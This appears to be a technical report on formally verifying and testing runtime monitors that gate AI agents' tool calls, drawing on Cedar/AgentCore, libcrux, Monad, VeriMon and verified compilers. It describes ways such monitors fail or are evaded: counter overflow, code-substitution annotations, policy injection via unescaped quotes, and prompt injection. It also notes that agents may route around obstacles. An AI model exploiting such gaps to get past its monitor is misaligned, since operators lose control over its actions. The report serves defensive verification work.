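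An honest attempt to prove that the code matches these specifications would have failed, because the two give different answers, and somebody would have found the mistake. Symbolic Software therefore can't be right that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. These faults are good evidence that nobody had run the proofs, but poor evidence that checked proofs are unreliable. The fourth fault, in the digital signature standard ML-DSA, is more worrying on that point because a wrong specification of multiplication makes proofs that rest on axioms unsound, and a proof assistant accepts axioms without checking them.

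Kobeissi sorts the failures at the verification boundary into five types and reports finding all of them in AWS's verified cryptographic library as well. He says the two projects differ in how well they document the boundary, whether they run the proofs automatically, and how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) describes the faults found up to then as bugs in unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms, then criticises Cryspen's translation tool hax.

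Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied publicly for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that not all of libcrux is verified, and that users must also trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. He described libcrux as a young library still in pre-release and acknowledged two bugs in it. One was in an unverified wrapper. The other was his own, in a fallback routine for processors that lack certain instructions, which his test machines never used. Symbolic Software says this second bug corrupted SHA-3 hashes, and therefore the keys and signatures that depend on them.

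He also gave the longest record available for any of these projects. HACL\*, an older library he helped develop, consists of 245,000 lines of verified F\*, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, people found errors in its high-level specifications twice and bugs in the unverified C more often, for instance on types of machine that the project did not test.

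Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM faults in response. Whether they refute him depends on what "verified code" includes. The Rust code was correct, but the specifications and the lemma were not, and Cryspen had told users that the module containing the lemma was verified. Bhargavan also wrote that every change to the repository must pass verification again before the developers accept it. This is hard to reconcile with a build that skips its slowest modules, unless "verification" means whatever the default settings check.

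More seriously, the reply omits both hpke-rs and the repeating counter. Symbolic Software also says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them days later. Bhargavan has since conceded part of the criticism, telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that sides firmly with Kobeissi.

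### Monad

Like the 300-call monitor, the Monad blockchain had a proved model and a separate program written by hand. Monad gains speed by agreeing on the order of transactions before executing them. When it accepts a transaction from Alice, it can therefore check only her balance from a few blocks earlier, and she may have spent the money since. If she cannot pay the transaction fee when her turn comes, execution stops and the chain halts. To prevent this, the design reserves 10 units of the currency in each account for fees, with some exceptions, and cancels transactions that would dip into the reserve.

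Category Labs, which develops Monad, described in 2026 how its engineers had modelled this design in Rocq and proved that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. While working on it, the engineers found a flaw in the draft design before anyone had written the code. The draft checked only the sender's balance, but a transaction sent by Bob can empty Alice's account if she has authorised a smart contract to act for her.

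They then wrote the check in C++ and introduced a bug that was not in the model. Monad runs transactions in parallel on provisional balances. It records the assumptions behind each transaction and reruns the transaction if any turn out to be false. Shortly before, another team member had changed the rules so that reading a balance no longer recorded an assumption about its exact value. This was sensible, since most operations only need to know that there is enough money. But the reserve check needs the correct starting balance, and the people who wrote it had not heard about the change. With unlucky timing, the check could use an out-of-date balance and let through a transaction that it should have cancelled.

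One node on the test network crashed when a transaction could not pay its fee. The other nodes ran the same transactions with different timing and were unaffected. The engineers fixed the bug long before the main network opened.

The engineers later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the function in the model. The specification for that proof rules out the bug, and Category Labs says that doing the proof earlier would have caught it. The specification was useful even without a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug when the engineers gave it the faulty code and the design document, but it found a counterexample when they gave it the formal specification and told it to look for one.

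Another of their proofs about C++ code exposed a different kind of error, in a function that read two neighbouring blocks of memory through a pointer to the first. This reaches the right bytes, but the C++ standard forbids it, so a compiler may assume it never happens and generate code that gives wrong answers. A model that described only the function's results would not contain this error. Claude missed it, even with a hint about what kind of bug to look for.

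Some of the reserve mechanism is still unproved. The proof assumes seven properties of the system that executes transactions. The other half of the check, which decides whether to accept a transaction, is written in Rust, and nobody has verified it.

### Where the defects lay

| Software | Unverified code | Specifications, models, proofs and proof tools | Breaches of a property with a checked proof |
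|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, in the Csmith tests (crashes left out) | 6 | 2 | none found |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 5 | none found |
| lean-zip | 2 | 0 | none found |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | none found |
| Monad's reserve check, after the design proof | 1 | 0 | none found |

The last column is less impressive than it looks. Code that meets a proof's assumptions cannot violate the theorem, so people will record any violation in another column. Monniaux and Boulmé make the same point about CompCert, whose bugs are in the trusted part "by construction".

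Comparisons with similar unverified software strongly suggest that the proofs prevented some bugs. Csmith found middle-end bugs in every compiler it tested except the one with a verified middle end. Eight months of searching found no protocol errors in the verified distributed systems, although such errors do occur in ordinary ones.

HACL\*'s 1,800 lines of unverified C make up little more than 1% of its C code, yet they had more bugs than any other part of the library. Some of that difference would probably exist even without the proofs. Code that deals with networks, disks and unusual processors is error-prone in any project, and people tend to leave it unverified because it is hard to model.

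These counts are weak evidence of how common defects are, because nobody chose the projects at random. Fonseca and colleagues picked three well-known prototypes, Kobeissi continued with a company whose code had already disappointed him, and Category Labs was reporting on its own work. The totals also grow with the effort spent looking. Symbolic Software had disclosed eleven vulnerabilities by early March 2026, according to its *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), and a month later it counted sixteen across six projects. lean-zip had only one night of fuzzing, so its two bugs do not show that it is safer than libcrux.

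Fuzzing is good at finding crashes but bad at finding wrong specifications, because a program can run correctly even if its specification is wrong. People found the errors in ML-KEM's specifications by reading them, and the gap in IronFleet's by deliberately breaking the server to see whether verification would fail. Where nobody has done either, a lack of reported specification errors is only weak evidence that the specification is correct.

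The good results are also easy to misapply to a monitor whose implementation is unchecked. CompCert's optimiser, Verdi's protocol code and lean-zip's decompressor have clean records, but in each case the program that runs comes from the definitions that the proofs are about. An engineer who reads a proved model and writes the monitor again in C produces code that the proofs don't cover, like Verdi's shim layer. Monad's reserve check also began as unchecked code with a proved design, and it crashed a node.

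## Testing the production code against the proved model

AWS develops Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Its engineers proved theorems about a model of Cedar and then wrote the production program separately by hand. Every night they run both on the same random inputs and compare the answers, but they have no refinement proof, which would establish that the program matches the model. AWS's AgentCore gateway also uses Cedar to decide which tool calls to allow, so Cedar's record shows how well testing can replace a refinement proof in a working agent monitor.

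### The path of one tool call

Suppose an agent that handles a company's correspondence tries to send an email with seven attachments. Its language model produces a request for the email tool, and the software around the model sends it to the gateway. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as an untrusted actor. The check takes place outside the agent because language models do not reliably distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can plant instructions in a tool's reply, a technique called prompt injection.

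The gateway passes Cedar a description of the request: who is asking (the principal), which tool they want (the action), what they are acting on (the resource), and the arguments of the call. An administrator has written two policies:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"SendEmail", resource);

forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"SendEmail", resource)
when { context.input.attachmentCount > 5 };
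```

Cedar's authorizer runs its evaluator on each policy. The email with seven attachments satisfies both the permit policy and the forbid policy. Forbid overrides permit, so Cedar denies the request and the call never reaches the tool. An email with three attachments satisfies only the permit policy, so Cedar allows it. Cedar denies a request to use a tool that no policy covers, because it denies anything that no policy permits.

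The attacker controls only part of this input. The number of attachments comes from the language model, but facts about the user come from an identity token that the model cannot alter. The policies come from the administrator, who may have had help writing them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service in which a language model drafts policies, automated reasoning flags conflicts, and people approve the result before it goes to the gateway.

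Cedar cannot express the 300-call cap because it evaluates only the current request. The cap requires Dogwood, the AWS language for rules about past calls. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's interpreter checks the condition on past events against its records and adds the result to the request as an extra field, and Cedar then evaluates the request. Cedar's theorems cover only that last step, so if the interpreter miscounts, Cedar will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number.

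### The Lean model and its theorems

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) calls this combination of proof and testing verification-guided development. The model is in Lean and the production code is in Rust. The model covers the evaluator, the authorizer, and a validator that checks policies before anyone uses them. The authorizer, which takes only a few lines, collects the forbid and permit policies that the request satisfies and returns "allow" if it finds at least one permit and no forbids.

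Three of the theorems matter most for a monitor:

- **Default deny.** If a request satisfies no permit policy, the authorizer denies it.
- **Forbid overrides permit.** If a request satisfies any forbid policy, the authorizer denies it.
- **Validator soundness.** If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, provided the request conforms to the schema, a description of the data that policies can refer to.

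Others establish that the order of the policies makes no difference and that every function in the model terminates.

The first two theorems follow almost directly from the authorizer's definition. Validator soundness took 4,686 lines of proof and, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, 18 person-days. Soundness matters because Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation ends in an error. If the administrator had typed `atachmentCount` in the forbid policy above, evaluation would fail on the missing field, Cedar would ignore the policy, and the agent could attach any number of files. AgentCore catches this kind of mistake by validating policies against a schema it generates from the tools' descriptions.

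The theorem does not rule out every error. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists arithmetic overflow as another way for evaluation to fail. If a forbid policy adds two arguments that an agent supplies, the agent could escape the policy by making their sum too large for Cedar's integers. The Rust code and the proved model both ignore the policy in that case, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

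Disselkoen and colleagues give these sizes, in lines of code:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The Rust code is longer because it includes optimisations, detailed error messages and some features that the model lacks. The parser, which turns a policy's text into a tree of expressions, makes up about a quarter of the Rust code and has no model. Lean had no library support for generating parsers, and the developers weren't sure what they could usefully prove about one.

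### How differential testing works

In differential testing, a program generates an input, gives it to both the model and the production code, and compares the outputs. The hard part is generating useful inputs. If the generator chose policies, data and requests independently, most policies would refer to users and fields that didn't exist, and most tests would exercise only the error handling. Cedar's generator therefore creates a schema first, then a set of users, groups and other objects that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that refer to those objects.

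These policies have correct types, so they leave much of the error handling untested. A second generator uses real names but allows conditions with type errors. The testing tool, cargo-fuzz, records which parts of the code each input reaches and favours inputs that reach new parts. The developers kept both generators because this feedback didn't lead the second one to well-typed policies, as they had hoped it would.

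They also found that tests could be weak despite good coverage figures. One generator's policies reached every line of the code, but many exercised only error handling. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the type-directed generator were simply `true` or `false`. A new generator, which builds expressions of many types, reduced that share to 9.7%.

A mismatch shows that the code does not refine the model, but not which of them is wrong. Disselkoen and colleagues list ten mismatches. From their descriptions, two were clearly errors in the Rust code and one was clearly an error in the model, which rejected `::`, a valid IPv6 address. None of the theorems concerns the format of addresses, so they were all true of the faulty model.

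They describe the other seven only as disagreements, which people had to settle by deciding what Cedar should do. For example, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IPv4 addresses, but the model did not. An early version of Cedar could also report the length of a string, which could mean bytes, Unicode code points or visible characters, and the model and the Rust code measured it differently. The developers removed the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

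The team also uses property-based testing, which checks a general property of the Rust code on random inputs and needs no model. To test the parser, they generate a policy as a tree, print it as text, parse the text, and check that the same tree comes back. The results up to 2024 were:

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust authorizer against Lean authorizer | 6 |
| Rust validator against Lean validator | 4 |
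| Printing and parsing a policy | 6 |
| Formatting and parsing a policy | 2 |
| Validator soundness on random policies | 3 |
| Random bytes given to the parser | 0 |
| Total | 21 |

Work on the proofs exposed four more bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The developers noticed it because Lean requires a proof that every recursive function terminates.

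### What the tests missed

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. The endless loop in the validator appears in both lists. For three of the nine, the tests ran the right component but never with an input that triggered the bug. Another three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically produce. The remaining three were in functions that no test called.

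A wrong implementation of `in` is the most worrying of the nine for a monitor. The expression `principal in Team::"interns"` should be true if the user belongs to that team, either directly or through another group. Rules about groups depend on this operation, and a wrong answer could cause Cedar to wrongly skip a forbid policy or apply a permit policy. The theorems about the model did not rule out this mistake because it was in the Rust evaluator, and the random tests never generated an input that revealed it. The developers fixed it before they released Cedar as open source.

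### Current practice

In 2024 the Cedar team ran each test for six hours a day. *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) describes nightly runs of about 12 hours, each with fresh data. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that about 100 million differential tests run each night, and that no version of Cedar ships unless its model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. A new feature needs a Lean model, property-based testing and differential testing before it can lose its experimental label.

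The developers save a smaller set of inputs from these runs and use it to check code changes without waiting for the nightly run. These inputs have caught bugs in early versions of new features. The collection now contains millions of cases, and Käldström, a Cedar maintainer, credits it with making it feasible to write another version of the authorizer in Go.

AWS applies the same method to tools that analyse policies, for example by checking whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests. Torlak modelled five such analyses in Lean and proved them correct in one working day, using a framework that had required 21,747 lines of proof. Developers then rewrote the framework and the analyses in Rust for production, and test the Rust version against the Lean one every day.

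### The CedarJava vulnerabilities

In July 2026, public vulnerability databases listed three flaws in CedarJava, a package that lets Java programs use Cedar. CedarJava converts each request to JSON and sends it to the Rust engine for a decision.

CVE-2026-55771 was a bug in a function that compares two identifiers. The function returned true when one of them was missing and false when a program compared an identifier with itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-55771* (2026) states that the bug did not affect Cedar's decisions, which the Rust engine makes. It could affect programs that used the function for their own checks.

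CVE-2026-55772 could affect decisions. The JSON format reserves the key `__entity` for references to objects such as users and groups, but CedarJava let ordinary data use it. Suppose a service lets customers label their files and copies the labels into a request. A customer who names a label `__entity` could make the Rust engine treat the data as a reference to an object. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an attack works only if the attacker controls the keys and a policy's condition uses the resulting value.

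CVE-2026-55773 allowed attackers to change the policies themselves. A function that turned values into Cedar source text did not escape quotation marks. Only services that used it to build policies from user input were exposed. An attacker could end a string early and add `|| true`, making a permit policy's condition always true. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) notes that adding `&& false` could disable a forbid policy in the same way.

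The developers have fixed all three flaws. The records name CedarJava as the affected software and do not mention AgentCore.

Comparing the Rust engine with the Lean model could not have exposed the two more serious flaws. In both cases the engine received the wrong request or policy, and if it evaluated that input correctly, the model would have given the same answer. A property-based test of the Java code might have caught them, for example by converting random data to JSON and back, but only if its generator sometimes produced reserved keys and quotation marks. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54442* records another flaw outside the engine, in a package that connects Cedar to the web framework Express.js. The package could authorise requests incorrectly.

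### What a clean run implies

Suppose testers draw N inputs independently from some distribution, and let p be the probability that an input drawn this way produces a mismatch. The probability that all N tests agree is (1 − p)^N. To find a 95% upper bound on p, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If 100 million tests run without a failure, the upper bound on the probability that a test fails is about 3 in 100 million. If the probability were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance.

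This is only a rough guide for Cedar, because its tests are not independent. The testing tool chooses new inputs based on which code earlier ones reached. The count also restarts whenever the relevant code changes. An average over all inputs can hide a high failure rate in a rare kind of input. If one test in a million uses a particular combination of features, a night of 100 million tests includes it about 100 times. A night with no failures then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for inputs with that combination.

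The greatest limitation is that the bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. The 300-call monitor with the 8-bit counter gives the same verdicts as the model for the first 300 calls of every session. If the generator never produces a session of more than 300 calls, even a trillion tests will find no mismatch. The bound of 3 in a trillion will be correct for those sessions, but the monitor will still give a wrong verdict in every longer one.

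A generator that can produce long sessions may still do so too rarely. Suppose it ends the session with probability 1/10 after each call, so the average session has ten calls. The probability that a session reaches call 301 is 0.9^300, or about 2 in 100 trillion. At 100 million sessions a night, testers would wait more than 1,400 years on average for the first one. Doubling the average to 20 calls raises the probability to 0.95^300, or about one in 5 million, and a single night would then produce about 20 such sessions.

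Coverage guidance would not help much here. The monitor executes the same lines from the first call to the 300th, so the tool cannot detect that a longer session is making progress. A coverage report would still give a useful hint by showing that the line that returns `DENY` never runs.

Testers who know the model can do much better by designing a session than by running random ones. One session of 301 requests is enough, or 256 if they compare the counts as well as the verdicts.

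For a monitor this small, testing can amount to a proof. The corrected version has a 16-bit counter, and the model can reach only the counts from 0 to 300. Testers can start the code at each of these 301 values and check that its verdict and next count match the model's. If the function depends only on the counter, and the counter starts at 0, these tests cover every case of the forward simulation. Cedar can't be tested exhaustively in this way, because there is no limit to the policies that people can write.

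### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An attacker can deliberately choose inputs that make the code fail. Someone who discovers that the 8-bit counter never refuses a call can instruct the agent to make 301 calls every time, which makes the failure rate 100%, whatever it was in testing. An agent may also find a gap without an attacker's help, since agents that run into an obstacle often try another route.

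Testing on real traffic is a better guide to ordinary use. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how engineers tested another authorization engine before deployment by comparing its behaviour with the existing system's on 10^15 production samples. If those samples were independent, finding no mismatches would put the mismatch rate for similar traffic below about 3 in 10^15. That bound would not cover an attacker's requests, which may be unlike any that ordinary customers have sent.

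AgentCore's design narrows the attacker's options. Someone who controls the language model can choose tools and arguments but cannot write policies or alter identity tokens, so they could exploit a difference between the Rust code and the proved model only if it appears under the policies already in force. The proved model, the Rust code and the testing setup are all public, so an operator could run the differential tests with its own policies and vary only what the agent controls. This would focus all the testing on inputs the attacker can reach, and would be a sensible addition to the general nightly run.

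### Why AWS tests this link instead of proving it

Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to prove that the production code matches the model. One was to write the whole production system in Lean, prove that it matched the simple model, and deploy the C code that the Lean compiler generates. This would have replaced testing with proof, but few developers know Lean, and it lacks many of the libraries that production software needs. Engineers fixing a failure might have had to trace it through generated C. C also does not prevent memory errors, so a bug in the Lean compiler could create a security hole. An AI agent attacking lean-zip later found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which suggests that this concern was justified.

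The other option was to verify the Rust code directly. In 2024 the tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only some coding styles, and sometimes worked poorly on large programs. Developers would have had to rewrite their code to suit the tools at each release, and the specification would probably have been harder to read than the Lean model.

These objections to Rust tools are weaker now. In the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, Pant (2026) presents two tools for proving Rust code correct. Verus checks conditions that developers write beside the code, and Aeneas translates the code into Lean. Pant, who leads formal-verification teams at AWS, still describes Cedar as relying on differential tests. AWS also runs Kani, another Rust verifier, on every change to Firecracker, the software that isolates customers' programs in its Lambda service. *Kani* reports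 that developers who add conditions to their code can now use the tool to prove fully that the code behaves correctly.

The standard library is still an obstacle. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that hand-written conditions covered only a small fraction of the library when progress levelled off around October 2025. A newer tool automatically sets up proofs for many more functions. But without hand-written conditions, Kani checks only basic safety properties, such as whether a function can crash, and a Rust evaluator that never crashes can still evaluate `in` incorrectly.

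Cedar also keeps changing. Adding dates and durations to the Lean model and its proofs took 26 person-days, according to Torlak, and extending the policy analyses to cover them took another eight. A proof about the Rust code would add to that work for every new feature, whereas the differential tests need only an updated model and generator.

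## Generating the code from the proved specification

Cedar's engineers considered writing the whole system in Lean and shipping the code that Lean generates, but decided against it. Projects that use extraction, the automatic generation of program code from definitions in a proof assistant, avoid the mistakes a programmer might make when translating by hand, such as reversing a comparison or choosing too small a counter. But the guarantee then depends on a code generator, a compiler and a runtime library, and programmers still have to write some of the code themselves.

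### From definitions to a running program

For the 300-call monitor, the Lean compiler translates `step` into C and discards the proofs, which have no effect at run time. An ordinary C compiler then produces machine code and links it with Lean's runtime library, which manages memory and handles large numbers.

Somebody must still write the glue code that reads each request, passes the current count to `step`, acts on the verdict and keeps the new count for the next request. If this code loses the count when the gateway restarts, a session can exceed 300 calls even though `step` returns the correct result every time.

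Rocq's extractor usually produces OCaml. Monniaux and Boulmé describe its work as mostly textual, since it removes the proofs, renames identifiers that clash with OCaml's reserved words, and prints the result. Rocq's types are richer than OCaml's, so the extractor sometimes inserts a cast that switches off OCaml's type checking at that point. Because of these casts, a bug in the extractor could in theory break memory safety. Monniaux and Boulmé traced no CompCert bug to the extractor, but they note that CompCert is perhaps the only major project that uses it, so it has had little testing.

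Isabelle can generate Haskell, OCaml or Scala code. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel described the translation as unverified in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), but expected that to change soon. For Lean, *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still lists the Lean compiler, the C compiler and the Lean runtime among the parts that users must trust.

| Stage | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
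| Definitions and theorems | proved | proved | proved |
| Code generator | trusted (produces C) | trusted in the standard extractor (usually produces OCaml) | trusted in the standard generator (produces Haskell, OCaml or Scala) |
| Ordinary compiler | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Runtime library | trusted | trusted | trusted |
| Hand-written glue | trusted | trusted | trusted |

The first row depends on the kernel. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq. They think a developer is highly unlikely to trigger one by accident and prove a false result that inspection and testing also miss.

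### How the counter fault can return

Code generated from the original `step` does not have the 8-bit fault. Compiled Lean programs store a small natural number in a machine word and switch to a big-number library when the number no longer fits. Rocq's default extraction also avoids the fault, but the code is slow because Rocq defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another, so the extracted 300 is a chain of 300 nested objects.

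Developers can tell the extractor to use OCaml's `int` instead, which has 63 bits on a 64-bit machine. Its largest value is 2⁶² − 1, and adding 1 to that gives a negative number. A monitor that counted a million calls a second would take about 146,000 years to reach that value, so this mapping is harmless for the cap. But Rocq does not require a proof that it is harmless, and would also accept a narrower type.

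The same thing can happen in Lean:

```lean
def bump8 (n : Nat) : Nat := (n + 1) % 256

@[implemented_by bump8]
def bump (n : Nat) : Nat := n + 1

def step (n : Nat) : Verdict × Nat :=
  if n ≥ 300 then (.deny, n) else (.allow, bump n)
```

In a proof, `bump n` means n + 1, so the theorem about the cap still holds and the kernel accepts it. In the compiled program, the annotation substitutes `bump8`, which wraps from 255 to 0 as the 8-bit counter did, so the count never reaches 300 and the monitor never refuses a call.

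Monniaux and Boulmé demonstrate the problem in Rocq with a function whose OCaml version returns a higher number each time the program calls it. Rocq assumes that a function always gives the same result for the same input. One can therefore prove that two calls return equal values, then run the program and see them differ.

Lean has a safer annotation, `@[csimp]`, which also substitutes faster code but requires a proof that the two functions are equal. That proof is impossible here because `bump` and `bump8` give different answers at 255. Developers can also put the machine type into the model. If the model stores the count in 8 bits and compares its value with 300, the overflow is part of the definition, and the proof of the cap fails. With 16 bits, the proof succeeds. Rocq has built-in 63-bit integers, so its users can do the same.

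### The theorems about CompCert and CakeML

A verified compiler is one whose developers have proved that it preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. Using one takes the ordinary compiler off the list of trusted parts. Wang and colleagues write out CompCert's theorem as follows. For every C program p, every assembly program a and every external interface ξ:

compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ BackwardSim(C_ξ(p), A_ξ(a))

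C_ξ(p) is the formal meaning of the C program p, and A_ξ(a) is that of the assembly program a. Both use the same interface ξ, which describes how functions outside the program respond. Backward simulation ensures that every observable behaviour of the assembly program, including events such as calls to external functions, matches one that the C program could have had. The assembly program is therefore an implementation that refines its model, the C program.

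Because the theorem covers all programs, CompCert's users don't have to prove anything about compiling their own. But it guarantees nothing when compilation fails, so a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy it. This let CompCert's developers leave the register allocator unverified and write a verified checker for its output, which stops the compilation if the allocation is wrong.

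The theorem has several assumptions:

- **The C program has no undefined behaviour.** If it reads past the end of an array, for example, the assembly program may do anything from then on.
- **The formal descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate.**
- **The unverified stages work.** At one end, these include the preprocessor and the pass that simplifies the parsed program and adds types to it, although much of the parser itself is verified. At the other end are the assembler and linker.

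A proof about a C program needs to use the same formal meaning of C as the compiler's proof. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, who gave this as a reason not to rely on CompCert. seL4's proofs are in Isabelle, and he could not be certain that both projects made the same assumptions about C.

A verified compiler such as CompCert would not have corrected the overflow in the 8-bit monitor. C defines what happens when a `uint8_t` overflows, so CompCert would preserve that behavior, and the compiled program would allow call 301 just as the source code does.

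CakeML is a functional language similar to OCaml, with a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. The compiler's correctness theorem extends to machine code, whereas CompCert's stops at assembly code. The theorem guarantees that, if the model of the processor is accurate, the machine code behaves as the source program does, except that it may stop early if it runs out of memory. CakeML programs use external functions for input and output, so any proof about what a program does in the world must also assume that those functions behave as specified.

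Ringer and colleagues also point out that CakeML's developers compiled the compiler with itself, so the compiler that people run is verified machine code. CompCert, by contrast, is an OCaml program, most of it extracted from Rocq, so its users must also trust the extractor and the OCaml compiler.

The out-of-memory exception matters for a monitor because a gateway might treat no response from the monitor as permission. Pancake, a low-level language that uses the later stages of the CakeML compiler, reduces this risk. Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* that Pancake's compiler calculates how much stack space a program can need, and that they have proved this amount is enough. The calculation works only if every function that calls itself does so as its last action. With enough stack, the machine code produces exactly the same input and output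 events as the source.

### Verified extraction

Neither theorem covers the step from a proof assistant's definitions to C or ML source code. Verifying that step requires a proof that the generated program computes what the definitions describe.

HOL4 has the most complete route from specification to machine code. Its mature verified extractor produces CakeML, which the verified CakeML compiler turns into machine code. Hupel and Nipkow published a verified compiler from Isabelle to CakeML in 2018. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) wanted to use it but found that it did not yet provide a route to machine code, so they rewrote their Isabelle definitions in HOL4 by hand.

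CertiCoq and Œuf compile Rocq definitions without going through OCaml. CertiCoq generates Clight, a simplified form of C that any C compiler can process. Œuf generates code in one of CompCert's intermediate languages, which CompCert then compiles. The MetaCoq project, which formalises Rocq within Rocq, has built a verified extraction to an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler, but the rest of that compiler and its runtime must still be trusted.

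Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that generating machine code directly is always safer than using the OCaml compiler. Developers find it hard to describe processor instructions and calling conventions correctly, and usually discover their mistakes by testing. The OCaml compiler has far more users than any code generator built for a few verified projects, so its errors are more likely to have been found.

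Lean doesn't appear to have a verified code generator yet, although people have started to verify compilers in it. Wang and colleagues ported CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean as CompCert4Lean, and *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes another compiler, developed with Claude Code. But CompCert4Lean compiles C, so for a monitor written in Lean it could at most replace the ordinary C compiler near the end of the chain. We would still have to trust the translation from Lean to C and the runtime, where an AI agent found the memory error described earlier.

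### VeriMon

VeriMon is a general-purpose monitor that its developers proved correct in Isabelle and then generated as OCaml code. It takes a stream of time-stamped events and a formula in metric first-order temporal logic, a language for statements about events, the data they carry and the time between them. For each position in the stream, VeriMon outputs the data values that make the formula true. To find violations of a rule, a user enters the rule's negation as the formula.

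*A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues) gives an example in which every event A(x) must be followed one or two time units later by an event B(x, y), for some y. A(d) and A(e) occur at time 1, B(d, f) at time 2 and B(e, f) at time 5. The paper's monitor, VeriMon, reports a violation for e, whose B event came too late. It can report this only when the events of time 5 arrive, because until then a suitable event at time 3 was still possible. A monitor that must decide before each call runs can't wait for later events, so it has to use rules about the past.

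The correctness theorem covers every rule in the supported part of the language and every stream whose time stamps never decrease. It has two parts:

- **Soundness.** Everything VeriMon reports is true according to the formal meaning of the rule.
- **Eventual completeness.** If a result is certain however the stream continues, VeriMon reports it after finitely many more events.

The proof is an induction like the one for the 300-call cap, but the claim it proves, about how the monitor's stored state relates to the events so far, is much more complicated. The supported part of the language excludes formulas with infinitely many answers, such as "A(x) did not happen", and rules that could wait for ever for a future event.

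Isabelle generated about 2,800 lines of OCaml from about 3,000 lines of definitions and proofs. To run this code, Schneider and colleagues added the parsers of an existing monitor, MonPoly, and about 130 lines of glue code. Users have to trust these additions, along with Isabelle's kernel and code generator and the OCaml compiler and runtime. If the parser misreads a rule, VeriMon will correctly enforce the misread rule instead of the one the user wrote.

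On a rule with conditions on both past and future events, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second, while MonPoly's own algorithm processed 23,000. VeriMon's simpler data structures explain at least part of the difference. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later proved several optimisations correct in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. They also added operations such as counts and sums, which make rules like the 300-call cap practical to write.

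VeriMon has also served as a reference for testing other monitors. Schneider and colleagues generated random rules and event streams and compared VeriMon's output with that of MonPoly and DejaVu, two established but unverified monitors. In unusual cases, both monitors' output departed from the standard meaning of the logic. Basin and colleagues repeated the test with their richer language and found more previously unknown bugs in MonPoly. These comparisons could not expose mistakes in MonPoly's parsers, because VeriMon uses the same ones.

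In October 2021, after the proof was complete, VeriMon's developers fixed a mistake in how it calculated medians, according to the change log of *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. The proof probably didn't expose the mistake because the formal definition of a median and the algorithm that computes it use the same function. An error in that function would be in both the specification and the code, so the code would still match the specification.

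### VeriPhy

VeriPhy generates monitors for physical systems such as robots. It takes a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, a machine-checked proof that the model is safe, and an unverified controller. It produces a program for ARM or x64 processors that runs the controller, checks each decision, and substitutes a safe action if the check fails.

Bohrer and colleagues illustrate this approach with a robot that must not hit an obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, V the maximum speed, and ε the longest time between two decisions. In the model, the robot may choose any speed from 0 to V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. The robot can travel at most εV before its next decision, and it moves only if d is at least that large when it decides, so d cannot become negative.

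A component called ModelPlex turns the model into a condition that a program can check, and proves that any decision satisfying it is one the model allows. For a proposed speed v⁺, the main part is:

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

This condition doesn't depend on how the controller reached its decision, so the controller can be as complicated as its designers like.

ModelPlex produces a second condition to check the surroundings. After each cycle, the program compares the new sensor readings with what the model permits. If the obstacle is moving towards the robot, which the model rules out, the readings may fail the check. If they do, the program reports a violation and hands control to unverified recovery code, and the guarantee no longer holds.

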